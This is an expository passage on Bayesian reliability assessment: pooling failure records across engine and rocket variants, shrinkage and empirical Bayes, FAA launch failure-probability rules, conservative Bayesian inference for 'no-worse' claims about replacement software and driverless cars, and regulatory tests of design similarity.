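Assuming a common rate can create a false trend as well as hide a bad variant. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963), the statistician Frank Proschan examined 213 intervals between air-conditioning failures on 13 Boeing 720 airliners. When he pooled the intervals, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had run since its last failure. But the records of the individual aircraft were consistent with constant rates. The rates differed between aircraft, and mixing them had produced the trend.

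Suppose half the pooled intervals come from aircraft that average 50 hours between failures and half from aircraft that average 150. Just after a repair, the pooled failure rate is the average of 1/50 and 1/150, or one failure per 75 hours. Only 2% of the intervals on the worse aircraft last beyond 200 hours, compared with 26% on the better ones. Nearly all the systems still running after 200 hours are therefore on the better aircraft, and the pooled rate has fallen to one failure per 133 hours, although no system has become more reliable.

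An airline that believed the trend might conclude that its repairs were making systems fragile, when it should have been looking for what was wrong with particular aircraft. An engine family's average shutdown rate can be misleading in a similar way. If a variant with a lower shutdown rate does a growing share of the flying, the family's rate falls even if every variant's rate stays the same.

### Exchangeability and shrinkage

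A hierarchical model allows the rates to differ, but it usually assumes that the variants are *exchangeable*. This means that, before seeing the data, the assessor has no reason to expect any one variant to be better or worse than another. Formally, swapping the variants' labels does not change the assessor's joint probability distribution for the rates. The assessor may still be sure that some variants are worse than others, as long as nothing indicates which.

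A convenient version of the model uses the gamma distribution from the previous section, which now describes how rates vary across the family:

λᵢ ~ Gamma(α, β) and xᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢtᵢ).

Here λᵢ is the failure rate of variant i, which has had xᵢ failures in tᵢ hours. Across the family, the mean rate is α/β and the standard deviation is the mean divided by √α. With Gamma(4, 400,000 hours), the mean is 0.010 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and the standard deviation is 0.005. About 4% of variants in this family would exceed the 180-minute limit of 0.02.

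Once α and β are known, the same update as before gives each variant a posterior mean of (α + x)/(β + t). Splitting that fraction gives

(α + x)/(β + t) = [t/(t + β)] × (x/t) + [β/(t + β)] × (α/β).

The estimate is a weighted average of the variant's own rate, x/t, and the family mean, α/β. The variant's own rate gets a weight of t/(t + β), and the family mean gets the rest. The two count equally when the variant's exposure t equals β, here 400,000 hours. Statisticians call the pull towards the family mean *shrinkage*.

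| | Newer variant | Older variant |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 3 shutdowns in 60,000 hours | 30 in 2,000,000 hours |
| Own rate per 1,000 hours | 0.050 | 0.0150 |
| Weight on its own record | 13% | 83% |
| Hierarchical estimate | 0.015 | 0.0142 |

The newer variant's estimated rate is more than three times the older one's when each is based only on its own record, but the two hierarchical estimates are nearly equal. The newer variant's hierarchical estimate is slightly below the common rate of 0.0160 because the family distribution also reflects other variants, whose rates are lower on average.

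### The newest variant borrows most

If the new variant does belong to the family, shrinkage makes the estimate of its rate much more accurate. Across variants drawn from this family, an estimate based only on 60,000 hours of a variant's own record has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.013 per 1,000 hours, which is more than the family's mean rate. Shrinkage reduces the error to 0.0047. For a variant with 2,000,000 hours, it reduces the error only from 0.0022 to 0.0020.

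The conclusion about the newer variant changes just as much. With almost no prior information, its record gives only a 7% probability that the variant's true rate is within the 180-minute limit. Using the family distribution as the prior raises this to 81%.

If the variant has a weakness that the rest of the family lacks, the same calculation hides it. Suppose its true rate is 0.04, twice the limit. If shutdowns occurred at exactly that rate, the hierarchical estimate would not exceed 0.02 until the variant had flown 200,000 engine-hours and had eight shutdowns.

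The three shutdowns are some warning that the variant may be different, because under the model a variant drawn from the family would have only about a 3% chance of three or more in its first 60,000 hours. An analyst could respond with a mixture prior like the one in the previous section, which starts with a 10% probability that the variant is an outsider and gives outsiders the vague distribution Gamma(1, 20,000). The shutdowns raise that probability to 32%, and the estimate becomes 0.026, which is above the limit, instead of 0.015, which is below it.

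The newest variant is also the one for which exchangeability is hardest to defend. Exchangeability requires the assessor to treat the order of the variants as irrelevant, but engineers usually know what they changed from one to the next. They may have corrected old faults, which would make the new variant more reliable, or raised the thrust, which could make it less reliable.

The records may also cover different stages of the variants' service lives, as they did for the 737NG and the older 737s. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* notes that the usual Poisson model sometimes fails because the rate changes over time. A fairer comparison would use each older variant's first 60,000 hours, if the manufacturer kept the data in that form. But those shorter records would contain fewer shutdowns, so they would provide less information about how much the variants differ.

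### Estimating the family distribution

*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate α and β from the family's records. Suppose six established variants have each flown 500,000 engine-hours and had 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 10 shutdowns. The average is five shutdowns, or 0.010 per 1,000 hours, and the sample variance of the counts is 11.2. If all six had the same rate, chance alone would produce a variance of about five, because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. The remaining 6.2 is the estimated variance due to real differences between the variants.

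For equal exposures of T hours, with mean count m and sample variance s², the estimates are

α = m²/(s² − m) and β = Tm/(s² − m).

The six records give α = 4.0 and β = 403,000 hours, almost exactly the family distribution in the example.

The estimate of the mean is fairly reliable because it rests on 30 shutdowns, but the estimate of the spread rests on only six variants. With fewer variants, the estimate of the spread can be close to useless. The table shows three sets of four variants, with 500,000 hours and an average of five shutdowns per variant. The last column gives the resulting estimate for the newer variant, which had three shutdowns in 60,000 hours.

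| Shutdowns in the four variants | Estimated family distribution | Estimate for the newer variant, per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 | No spread, every rate equal to 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1, 4, 6, 9 | Gamma(3.9, 395,000) | 0.015 |
| 1, 2, 6, 11 | Gamma(1.6, 160,000) | 0.021 |

One family could easily produce all three sets by chance. In the top row, the counts vary less than they normally would by chance, so the estimated difference between the variants is zero and the newer one's own record gets no weight. If a family's true distribution is Gamma(4, 400,000), four variants with 20 shutdowns between them will produce this estimate about 30% of the time. The error is also in the dangerous direction, because it leads to the most borrowing when the data provide the least evidence about whether borrowing is justified.

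Another weakness of empirical Bayes is that it treats the estimated α and β as exact, so it understates uncertainty when there are few variants. If the analyst includes the new variant's record when estimating the family distribution, that record counts twice, in the prior and again in the likelihood.

The usual remedy is to treat α and β as uncertain too. *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (Kaplan, 1983) does this by applying Bayes' theorem twice. In a nuclear risk assessment, for example, the analyst might want the failure rate of a pump at one plant. The analyst first uses the records of similar pumps at other plants to update beliefs about the family distribution. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty in α and β gives a generic prior, which the analyst then updates with the plant's own record. If the first stage leaves out that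 plant's record, the result is the same as that of a full hierarchical analysis of all the plants.

For example, suppose the other variants' records leave an analyst thinking the three family distributions in the table are equally probable. The newer variant's shutdowns are most probable under the widest distribution, so that distribution's probability rises from 33% to 40%, and the probability of no spread falls to 26%. The final estimate is 0.016, almost the same as from Gamma(4, 400,000) alone. But the probability that the newer variant exceeds the 180-minute limit is about 26% instead of 19%, because the calculation now includes uncertainty about the family's spread.

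Analysts used the two-stage method partly because the full model was hard to compute. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* calls it an older approach that earlier guidance favoured because software and computers were limited. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2003 parameter-estimation handbook covers both empirical Bayes and full hierarchical models. Free software has since made the full models easy to run, but the analyst still has to choose the shape of the family distribution.

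Kelly and Atwood warn that the mean of the average distribution across the population can be very sensitive to the shape the analyst assumes. The shape also determines how often variants have exceptionally high rates. Under Gamma(4, 400,000), about three variants in a million would have a rate above 0.05 per 1,000 hours. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put about one in 7,400 above that rate, some 40 times as many. Six variants are too few to tell which tail is right, because under the gamma distribution it would usually take hundreds of thousands to see even one rate that high.

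Some methods do not assume a particular shape for the distribution of reliability across the family. *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* tested several approaches on simulated data and on component records from the nuclear industry. It found that a nonparametric method could have a lower total squared error than other Bayesian methods or estimates from each component's own record. That is good evidence for pooling when an analyst needs hundreds of estimates and cares about their overall accuracy. A regulator deciding on one new engine needs more evidence, because the total error can fall while the estimates for unusual members of the family get worse.

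In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) doubt that assessors can justify the beliefs a two-stage model requires, particularly for software.

### Allowing for known differences

An analyst who knows why some variants should be worse than others can include the reason in the model. A *covariate* is a measured characteristic, such as thrust or the number of takeoffs per hour, that helps predict the failure rate. The family mean then varies with the covariate. One common form is

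log μᵢ = a + b × thrustᵢ,

where μᵢ is the expected rate for variants with that thrust, and the analyst estimates a and b from the records. The model no longer assumes that nothing distinguishes the variants. It assumes only that nothing does so once thrust has been taken into account.

Suppose the newer variant has more thrust than its relatives, and the fitted line predicts a rate of 0.020 for it instead of the family's 0.010. Suppose also that thrust explains enough of the variation to cut the remaining standard deviation from 50% of the mean to 25%. The prior becomes Gamma(16, 800,000), and the estimate rises from 0.015 to 0.022. The variant's own record now gets a weight of only 7%, because the model assumes less uncertainty about the variant's rate.

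That claim needs enough variants to support it. With six, an analyst has only six points for estimating a slope and a spread, and one unusual variant could determine both. A new derivative is also often the most powerful version yet, so the analyst has to extend the line beyond the data. Failures that begin only above a certain thrust would not follow that line.

Takeoffs per hour can be easier to handle, since the exposure can include them directly. If a shutdown occurs with probability p on each takeoff and at a rate r per hour during the rest of the flight, a variant with n takeoffs and h other hours should average pn + rh shutdowns. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.00001 and r is 0.000005. A fleet averaging one hour per takeoff would have 0.015 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and a fleet averaging eight hours would have about 0.006, although the engines are identical. A model that counted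 only hours would attribute this difference to the variants and borrow too little. If all the older variants flew long routes, it could instead underestimate the rate for a new variant that will fly short ones.

A covariate can also describe the manufacturer. Johnson, Moosman and Cotter (2005), in *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems*, developed a model for systems with little or no record. It includes a "quality" index that lets analysts treat products from experienced and inexperienced manufacturers separately. The index bases trust in a manufacturer on measured results, both from its own few projects and from other manufacturers with similar experience. New rockets are an obvious use for such a model, because their manufacturers range from companies with many launches to companies with none.

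### New rockets

US launch rules require this kind of borrowing. Section 450.131 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, in the version current in August 2026, requires anyone analysing the safety of a launch or re-entry to estimate the probability that the vehicle will fail. If the vehicle or stage has flown fewer than two times, the estimate must reflect the outcomes of all earlier flights of "vehicles developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". After two flights, it must account for all the vehicle's own flights "in a statistically valid manner", including data on mishaps and anomalies.

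Unlike an applicant for ETOPS credit, a rocket operator must count every comparable flight, including failures. The borrowed record will often work against the operator, because new rockets fail much more often than mature ones.

The estimate also serves a different purpose from an engine's shutdown rate. The operator uses it to calculate the risk to people on the ground, and the expected number of public casualties from a launch must not exceed 0.0001. If a failure would cause an average of 0.0003 casualties, a rocket with a 20% chance of failing would meet that limit, and one with a 50% chance would not. There is no maximum failure probability under this section, so an operator may still be able to launch an unreliable rocket over an empty ocean.

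Section 450.131 does not define "similar circumstances", and the choice can have a large effect. For flights that either succeed or fail, the equivalent of the gamma distribution is the beta distribution. If failure probabilities in a family follow Beta(a, b), a rocket with x failures in n flights has an estimated failure probability of

(a + x)/(a + b + n).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the failure probabilities of new rockets follow Beta(2, 6) for experienced companies, averaging 25%, and Beta(6, 4) for inexperienced ones, averaging 60%. After two successful flights, a rocket's estimated failure probability is 20% if it is grouped with the experienced companies and 50% if it is grouped with the others. In the example above, whether the operator may launch depends on which group is used.

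Two flights are therefore a small basis for switching to a rocket's own record. An operator that used only its own results after two successes would observe a failure rate of zero, which isn't credible. The rule allows a better estimate, because a statistically valid method can combine the rocket's flights with a prior from similar vehicles. But after two flights, it no longer expressly requires the overall failure probability to account for other vehicles' results.

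It still requires them when the operator divides that probability between phases of flight and types of failure. At this step, the Code of Federal Regulations also calls for evidence from the developer's or operator's own earlier vehicles, stages and components. That evidence may include experience with similar designs, similar development and testing processes, and similarly experienced teams. These factors resemble the covariates in a hierarchical model, although the section lets the operator decide how much weight to give each.

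The rule applies to stages as well as whole vehicles. If a derivative rocket combines a proven first stage with a new upper stage, the first stage's own flights count towards its reliability estimate, and only the new stage's estimate depends on other vehicles' records. However, the joint between the two stages is also new, and a failure there would not appear in either stage's record.

The operator must also assume that the conditional failure rate, meaning the rate among vehicles that have survived so far, is constant within each phase of flight unless there is "clear and convincing evidence" of another pattern. This helps guard against Proschan's false trend, since pooled records of good and bad rockets could show the failure rate falling during a phase only because the bad ones had already failed.

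The requirement to use similar vehicles is older than the current rule. The previous rule for launches, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Probability of failure analysis*, used nearly the same words and was due to remain in effect until March 2026. The FAA and the US Air Force had also developed a guide for estimating failure probabilities for new expendable rockets. The FAA's draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis* gives an example of how operators can comply with section 450.131, and the agency has invited public comments on the draft.

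## What a belief that the new version is no worse can support

When a nuclear plant replaces the software that shuts down its reactor in an emergency, there may be only one earlier system. An analyst then cannot estimate how much reliability varies between versions. But the engineers have usually designed the new system to do the same job in the same plant, and they have reasons to think it is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how far that belief can support a claim about the new system's reliability.

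They doubted that assessors can justify the beliefs a two-stage model requires, and they also objected to its assumption that experience with the older systems applies fully to the new one. This assumption is reasonable for identical systems in identical conditions, but it is hard to demonstrate for software, especially when a manufacturer's evidence comes from control systems in different industries.

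Their own method uses the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that a system fails the next time it has to act. A shutdown system with a pfd of 0.001 would fail in one emergency out of 1,000 on average. If A is the old system and B the new one, the *no-worse claim* is

P(pfd_B ≤ pfd_A) = c,

where c is the assessor's confidence that B is at least as reliable as A. The two systems need not have similar pfds, because B may be far better. The claim also sets no limit on how bad B could be if it turns out to be worse.

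Regulators already use informal versions of this idea, such as "substantial equivalence" for US medical devices. Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody had defined these versions mathematically or studied what they imply.

### How a small doubt dominates

Suppose the assessor knows that the old system's pfd is exactly p_A. With probability c, the new system's pfd is at most p_A. With probability 1 − c it is higher, and it could be as high as 1, which would mean that the system always fails. The expected pfd therefore satisfies

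E[pfd_B] ≤ c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c.

This expected value is also the probability that the new system fails on its next demand, taking the assessor's uncertainty into account. If p_A is 0.001 and c is 0.95, the bound is 0.00095 + 0.05 = 0.05095. That is about 51 times the old system's pfd, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt.

A more reliable predecessor would barely lower the bound. If the old system's pfd were 0.0001, the bound would still be 0.050. Raising c to 0.99 instead would reduce it to 0.011. Before the new system is tested, evidence about the change therefore helps the assessor much more than further evidence about the old system.

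### Conservative Bayesian inference

This bound is a simple case of *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* (2011). CBI has four steps:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001.
2. The analyst considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.
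3. The analyst updates each prior with the test results, using Bayes' theorem.
4. The analyst reports the worst result that any of these priors gives.

There are infinitely many possible priors, so analysts find the worst one mathematically. It usually puts all the probability on a few values. In this example, the worst prior before testing puts 90% on a pfd of 0.0001 and 10% on a pfd of 1, which gives an expected pfd of 0.10.

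After 1,000 tests without a failure, a pfd of 1 is impossible. A system with a pfd barely above 0.0001 would very likely pass the tests, but such a low pfd would add little to the expected value. The worst case is a pfd of about 0.0011, which gives a system roughly a one-in-three chance of passing all 1,000 tests. With 10% of the prior probability on that value, the expected pfd after the tests is 0.00014.

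CBI removes the need to specify a whole distribution, but it still assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use, and that the testers recognise every failure.

### Testing the new system

In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the two doubts do not overlap and add up to 11%, so the assessor can be only 89% sure that the new system's pfd is at most 0.001.

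The table shows how the worst-case expected pfd falls as the new system passes tests. The last column adds a belief that the old system has a 50% chance of containing no faults. For comparison, the second column gives the result for an assessor who ignores the old system and treats every pfd as equally likely.

| Clean tests of the new system | Ignoring the old system | Using the bound on the old system | Also allowing that the old system may be fault-free |
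|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

Ten clean tests reduce the bound from 0.11 to about 0.005, because a system that failed on half its demands would have only a 0.1% chance of passing all ten. The assessor who ignored the old system is still at 0.083 after the same tests. The old record is therefore very useful when the new system has had few tests.

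In the third column, the bound then stops falling at 0.001, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has said only that the old pfd is probably no higher than 0.001, so it could be exactly 0.001. The no-worse claim allows the new pfd to be the same. To support a stronger conclusion, the assessor needs a reason to think that the old pfd might be much lower than 0.001.

The possibility of a fault-free system provides such a reason. Software does not wear out, so a simple enough program might contain no faults and never fail. If the old system has a 50% chance of being fault-free, and we are 90% confident that the new one is no worse, there is at least a 40% chance that both are fault-free. Tests without failures can raise that probability towards 100%, so the bound keeps falling.

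The 50% figure needs its own evidence. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) used the records of several earlier systems that came from the same development process and had run for a long time without failure. This approach relies on trust in the maker's methods, so Littlewood and Strigini's warning about short runs of successful projects applies.

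An assessor who knows more about the old system can use a complete distribution for its pfd. In another example from Littlewood and colleagues, the distribution averages about 0.001 but gives much lower values a substantial probability. With c at 0.9, the bound is 0.00026 after 10,000 clean tests. The 10% doubt about the new system keeps the bound from ever falling below about 0.0001, because the old system's pfd has only a 10% chance of being lower than that.

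### Copying the old system's distribution

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's distribution as the new system's prior and update it with the new tests. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this seemingly cautious method can be too optimistic.

Suppose the old system has a pfd of 0.00001 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it has a gross fault that makes its pfd 0.1. Suppose also that the change would have no effect on a good system but would reduce the gross fault to a moderate one, with a pfd of 0.001. The new system is then at least as good as the old one in both cases.

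| Prior for the new system | Expected pfd before testing | Expected pfd after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the old system | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| Bad case improved to 0.001 | 0.00011 | 0.00005 |

The copied prior is the more cautious of the two before testing, but after the system passes 1,000 tests it gives an expected pfd only a fifth as high as the other prior does. A system with a pfd of 0.1 has almost no chance of passing that many tests, so an assessor who uses the copied prior concludes that the system must be the good one. A system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing, and an assessor whose prior includes that possibility still gives it a probability of about 4% after the tests.

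The improvement has made any remaining fault harder to detect, so a test without failures is weaker evidence that the system has no fault, even though the system is no less reliable than before.

The error from copying the old distribution can grow with more testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples with c = 1, the worst-case expected pfd after 100,000 clean tests is 0.000026, while copying the old distribution would give 0.000009, about a third as much. Counting a predecessor's full record with a borrowing weight of 1 also copies the old distribution, so it is not automatically cautious, even when the new design is certain to be an improvement.

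### Evidence that the new version is no worse

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which an assessor had stated c as a number. They suggested 0.5 as a cautious value after a bug fix, because fixes succeed more often than they make software worse. If the old system's pfd is known to be 0.001, a c of 0.5 gives a useless bound of 0.50 before testing. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.0013, compared with 0.0010 for a c of 0.95. A rough value of c can therefore be enough after moderate testing, provided the assessor does not need a bound well below 0.001.

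Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, described several kinds of evidence for a claim that the new version is no worse. Engineers may have used better development methods, removed known defects or added an independent safety monitor. The old evidence may come from tests that were harsher than real use, or the operator may be moving an established product to easier conditions. In each case, the remaining doubt should reflect how often similar changes have made things worse.

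They also replaced the expected pfd with the assessor's confidence that the pfd is below a required limit, which led to an awkward result. In one of their examples, a company has tested a driverless car in one city and wants to use it in another. The required limit is one fatal event per 100 million miles. For each city, the company is 90% confident that the car meets a target 100 times stricter than that. For the table below, it is also 95% confident that the car is no worse in the second city than in the first.

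| Miles without a fatality in the first city | Worst-case confidence for the second city, before driving there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 460 million | 94% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 100 billion | Under 0.1% |

More good experience in the first city eventually reduces confidence in the second, because the no-worse claim leaves a 5% doubt without specifying when it applies. In the worst case, all of that doubt applies when the car is almost perfect in the first city but just misses the limit in the second. Under this assumption, as clean miles accumulate, the car becomes more likely to be almost perfect in the first city and also more likely to miss the limit in the second.

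Although no fleet is likely to drive 100 billion miles without a death, the example shows that the no-worse claim does not express what most people mean by an improvement. If the car turned out to be extremely safe in the first city, they would still expect it to be no less safe in the second.

### Improvement however good the old system was

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) made that expectation part of the claim. Under *unconditional improvement*, the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one is the same whatever the old system's pfd. Further failure-free operation of the old system then no longer reduces confidence in the new one.

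In the two-city example, confidence would approach 95% as the clean record in the first city grew, even before the car had driven in the second. Without that record, the car would need 75.5 million clean miles in the second city to reach 95%. The benefit is greatest right after the change and shrinks as the new record grows.

If a regulator required 95% confidence, a long enough old record could in theory make new testing almost unnecessary. The result would then depend almost entirely on the 95% confidence in the improvement, with no new experience to check it.

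The kind of change determines whether an assessor can claim unconditional improvement. If the change adds an independent monitor that can stop a dangerous action, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. That reasoning holds however good the old system was, although a design error in the monitor could still cause harm.

The claim is much harder to defend for a replacement that engineers write from scratch. They may know that systems built with the new methods are at least as good as those built with the old methods 95% of the time. But if the old system was exceptionally good for its type, its replacement has a smaller chance of matching it. The long clean record that makes a predecessor attractive to borrow from is also evidence that it was exceptional.

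Frequent software updates raise a further problem, because developers may change a driverless car to improve its performance rather than its safety. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues left it to future work to combine such changes with those that probably improve safety.

### The same car in a different season

The same mathematics applies when the system stays fixed and its surroundings change. The claim is then that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues gave the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4. The belief that the platform would face no worse conditions on Ariane 5 was wrong.

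*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies CBI to a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The car does not change, so the example is not direct evidence about borrowing from an earlier software version. The paper leaves changes to the system for future work.

They assumed that difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They took this as a reason for 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, but did not calculate the 90% from those percentages. They also assumed, for each season, 80% confidence that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The required limit was one in 1,000.

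They reported that, with 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises worst-case confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. They estimated that the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and found that the benefit levels off with more winter scenarios.

The reported percentages seem too high for these assumptions. The table below gives a prior that satisfies all of them.

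| Probability | Chance of failure per winter scenario | Chance of failure per summer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 0.001 |
| 10% | Just over 0.001 | Just over 0.001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 |

This prior gives 84.7% confidence that the car meets the summer limit after 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, so the worst-case confidence cannot be as high as 89.9%. Salako and colleagues' formula for the same beliefs gives a rise from 82.7% to 84.7%. By that calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so the estimate of 120 is at least the right order of magnitude.

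The formula also suggests that confidence would eventually fall after levelling off. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stopped at 1,000 winter scenarios. With 200 summer scenarios, confidence would peak at about 86% after 2,200 winter ones and fall to 76% after 10,000. This is the same reversal as in the two-city example, but a developer could easily do this much testing. Assuming unconditional improvement would prevent the reversal.

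### Is CBI too pessimistic?

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) argue that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, not the worst-case prior, which shows what those constraints fail to rule out. The prior can therefore include probabilities that few engineers would take seriously, such as a 10% chance that a new shutdown system always fails. If the result seems too pessimistic, the assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports.

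For example, the engineers may be confident that the new system has no fault worse than a certain size. Strigini (2025) calls this kind of argument a "backup". Suppose the old system's pfd is 0.001, c is 0.95, and the engineers can show that the new system's pfd is at most 0.01 even if the no-worse claim is false. The bound before testing then falls from 0.051 to 0.0015. After a few hundred clean tests the backup no longer helps, because the tests have made a pfd above 0.01 improbable.

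Leaving out information about the pfd can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad compared how many failure-free tests would give 99% confidence that the next 46 demands would all succeed. An assessor who treats every pfd as equally likely needs 4,602. In one version of their CBI calculation, the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this distribution assigns to three ranges of pfd, and needs 46,861.

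That tenfold increase results from not knowing how the probability is spread within each range. It is worth accepting if the assessor has no good reason to choose a particular distribution. But the original distribution is implausible for a safety system, because it gives a 50% chance that the system fails on more than half its demands. The comparison therefore does not show how pessimistic CBI would be with realistic beliefs.

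Salako and Muhammad also describe CBI's conservatism as relative, because the worst prior depends on the claim, the evidence and the statistical model. For example, a prior that gives the worst expected pfd may not give the worst confidence that the pfd is below a limit. An assessor therefore cannot assume that the worst-case prior for one question is conservative for another.

Even CBI can be too optimistic if the statistical model is wrong. The results above assume that each test is independent of the others. If the tests are completely dependent, every test has the same outcome as the first, so 1,000 clean tests provide no more evidence than one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability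 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may eventually lose confidence as clean results accumulate, because a very long clean run can suggest that the tests repeat one another.

Littlewood and colleagues accept that CBI may sometimes be too cautious to use directly in a safety case. They suggest using it to check more optimistic methods, by working out what an assessor would have to believe for CBI to give the same answer. Suppose an applicant is replacing a system whose pfd is 0.001 and claims, before any tests, that the new one has an expected pfd of 0.002. With no backup argument, CBI would give that figure only if the applicant were 99.9% confident that the new system was no worse. A regulator can then ask what evidence supports so much confidence.

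## Judging whether two designs are similar enough

A borrowing weight or a no-worse claim depends on a judgement that the new design resembles the old one. A short record is not enough to confirm this, so engineers have to compare the two designs and how people will use, protect and maintain them.

### What has to match

A failure enters a record only after several things have happened. The system meets a difficult situation and mishandles it, nothing around the system stops the error, and someone writes the failure down. A simple model multiplies these together:

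recorded failure rate = d × q × (1 − b) × r.

Here, d is how many times per hour the difficult situation arises, q is the chance that the system mishandles it, b is the chance that a protection blocks the error, and r is the chance that someone records the failure.

Suppose the situation arises once in 1,000 hours. The system mishandles it 1% of the time, a protection blocks 99% of the errors, and operators report half of those that get through. The record then contains one failure per 20 million hours. If the next product has the same system but no protection, harmful failures become 100 times as frequent.

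q depends largely on the design, but also on manufacture and maintenance. A new supplier or an inexperienced repair crew can raise q even if the design stays the same. A shipping cap left in a 777's oil line is one example. The conditions of use determine d.

The recording practice, r, can make two identical products look different. In *Method for Developing Equipment Failure Rate K Factors*, a Boeing report from the 1970s, Rise wrote that the company's reliability specialists were concerned that the definition of a failure varied between programmes and even within one. The measure of exposure can also mislead, because flight hours leave out the time equipment spends in storage, on standby or warming up.

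Design similarity is the easiest kind to document, because the maker has the drawings or source code for both products. It is also the least complete, since two products with the same design can still differ in d, b and r.

### Small changes in machines and in software

A small change to a mechanical part usually has a small effect, which engineers can estimate and leave a margin for. Under the FAA's assumption about engine vibration, for example, damage rises steeply but smoothly, so 1% more vibration does about 6% more damage and 5% more does about 32% more. Resonance is one exception, because a slight change in speed can make a blade vibrate violently.

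Software has no comparable smoothness. A signed 16-bit integer can hold values up to 32,767, so a program that stores a measurement in this form may work every time the value is 32,767 and fail every time it is 32,768.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on the next leap day. Running more copies would not help, because they would all fail on the same day.

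Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should not treat software failures like random hardware failures. The opposing view, which they attribute to Ladkin and Littlewood, is that a program always fails on certain inputs, but nobody knows when those inputs will arrive, so its failures can still be modelled as random. This model is reasonable as long as future inputs resemble past ones. On either view, one design's software record is useful for judging another only if the two are used under closely matching conditions.

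The proportion of code that stays the same is a poor measure of similarity. Defects tend to cluster, and Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defects. An assessor who knows only that an update rewrites one component in ten therefore cannot tell whether it will leave the failure rate unchanged or multiply it.

### How standards and regulators draw the line

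Standards bodies and regulators have several formal tests of similarity. A component is *proven in use* if its own service experience can replace some of the usual evidence about its development. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, allow this. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a similar provision called product service history.

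The FDA's 510(k) process lets a company sell a new medical device if it is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. Section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, known as the changed product rule, determines whether a modified aircraft must meet today's safety standards or may keep some of those that applied to the original.

| Test | What must match | Who decides | What is too large a change |
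|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, proven in use | The component, its functions and its conditions of use | The system's builder and a safety assessor | Any difference, unless analysis and tests show that the risk of dangerous faults is still low enough |
| ISO 26262 Part 8, proven in use | A component that is identical or nearly so, and its use in the vehicle | The vehicle maker or supplier, subject to review | One that could affect safety and that the old field data do not cover |
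| DO-178C, product service history | The software version and operating environment | The aviation authority | One that makes the old history irrelevant |
| 510(k), substantial equivalence | The intended use, and either the technology or its safety and effectiveness | The FDA | A new intended use, or new technology that raises different questions of safety or effectiveness |
| Section 21.101, changed product rule | The general configuration, principles of construction and certification assumptions | The FAA | A "significant" change, judged together with relevant earlier changes |

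IEC 61508 includes the most explicit figures, though only as guidance. Its *safety integrity levels* run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. According to Daniels and Tudor, a system that operates continuously needs 3 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence at level 1 and 3 billion at level 4. A system that acts only on demand needs 300 failure-free demands at level 1 and 300,000 at level 4.

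A thousand copies of the leap-year program would accumulate 35 million hours without failure in four years, more than the 30 million needed for level 2. An assessor should reject that record because no copy has yet run on 29 February, but would know to do so only if they had thought of leap years.

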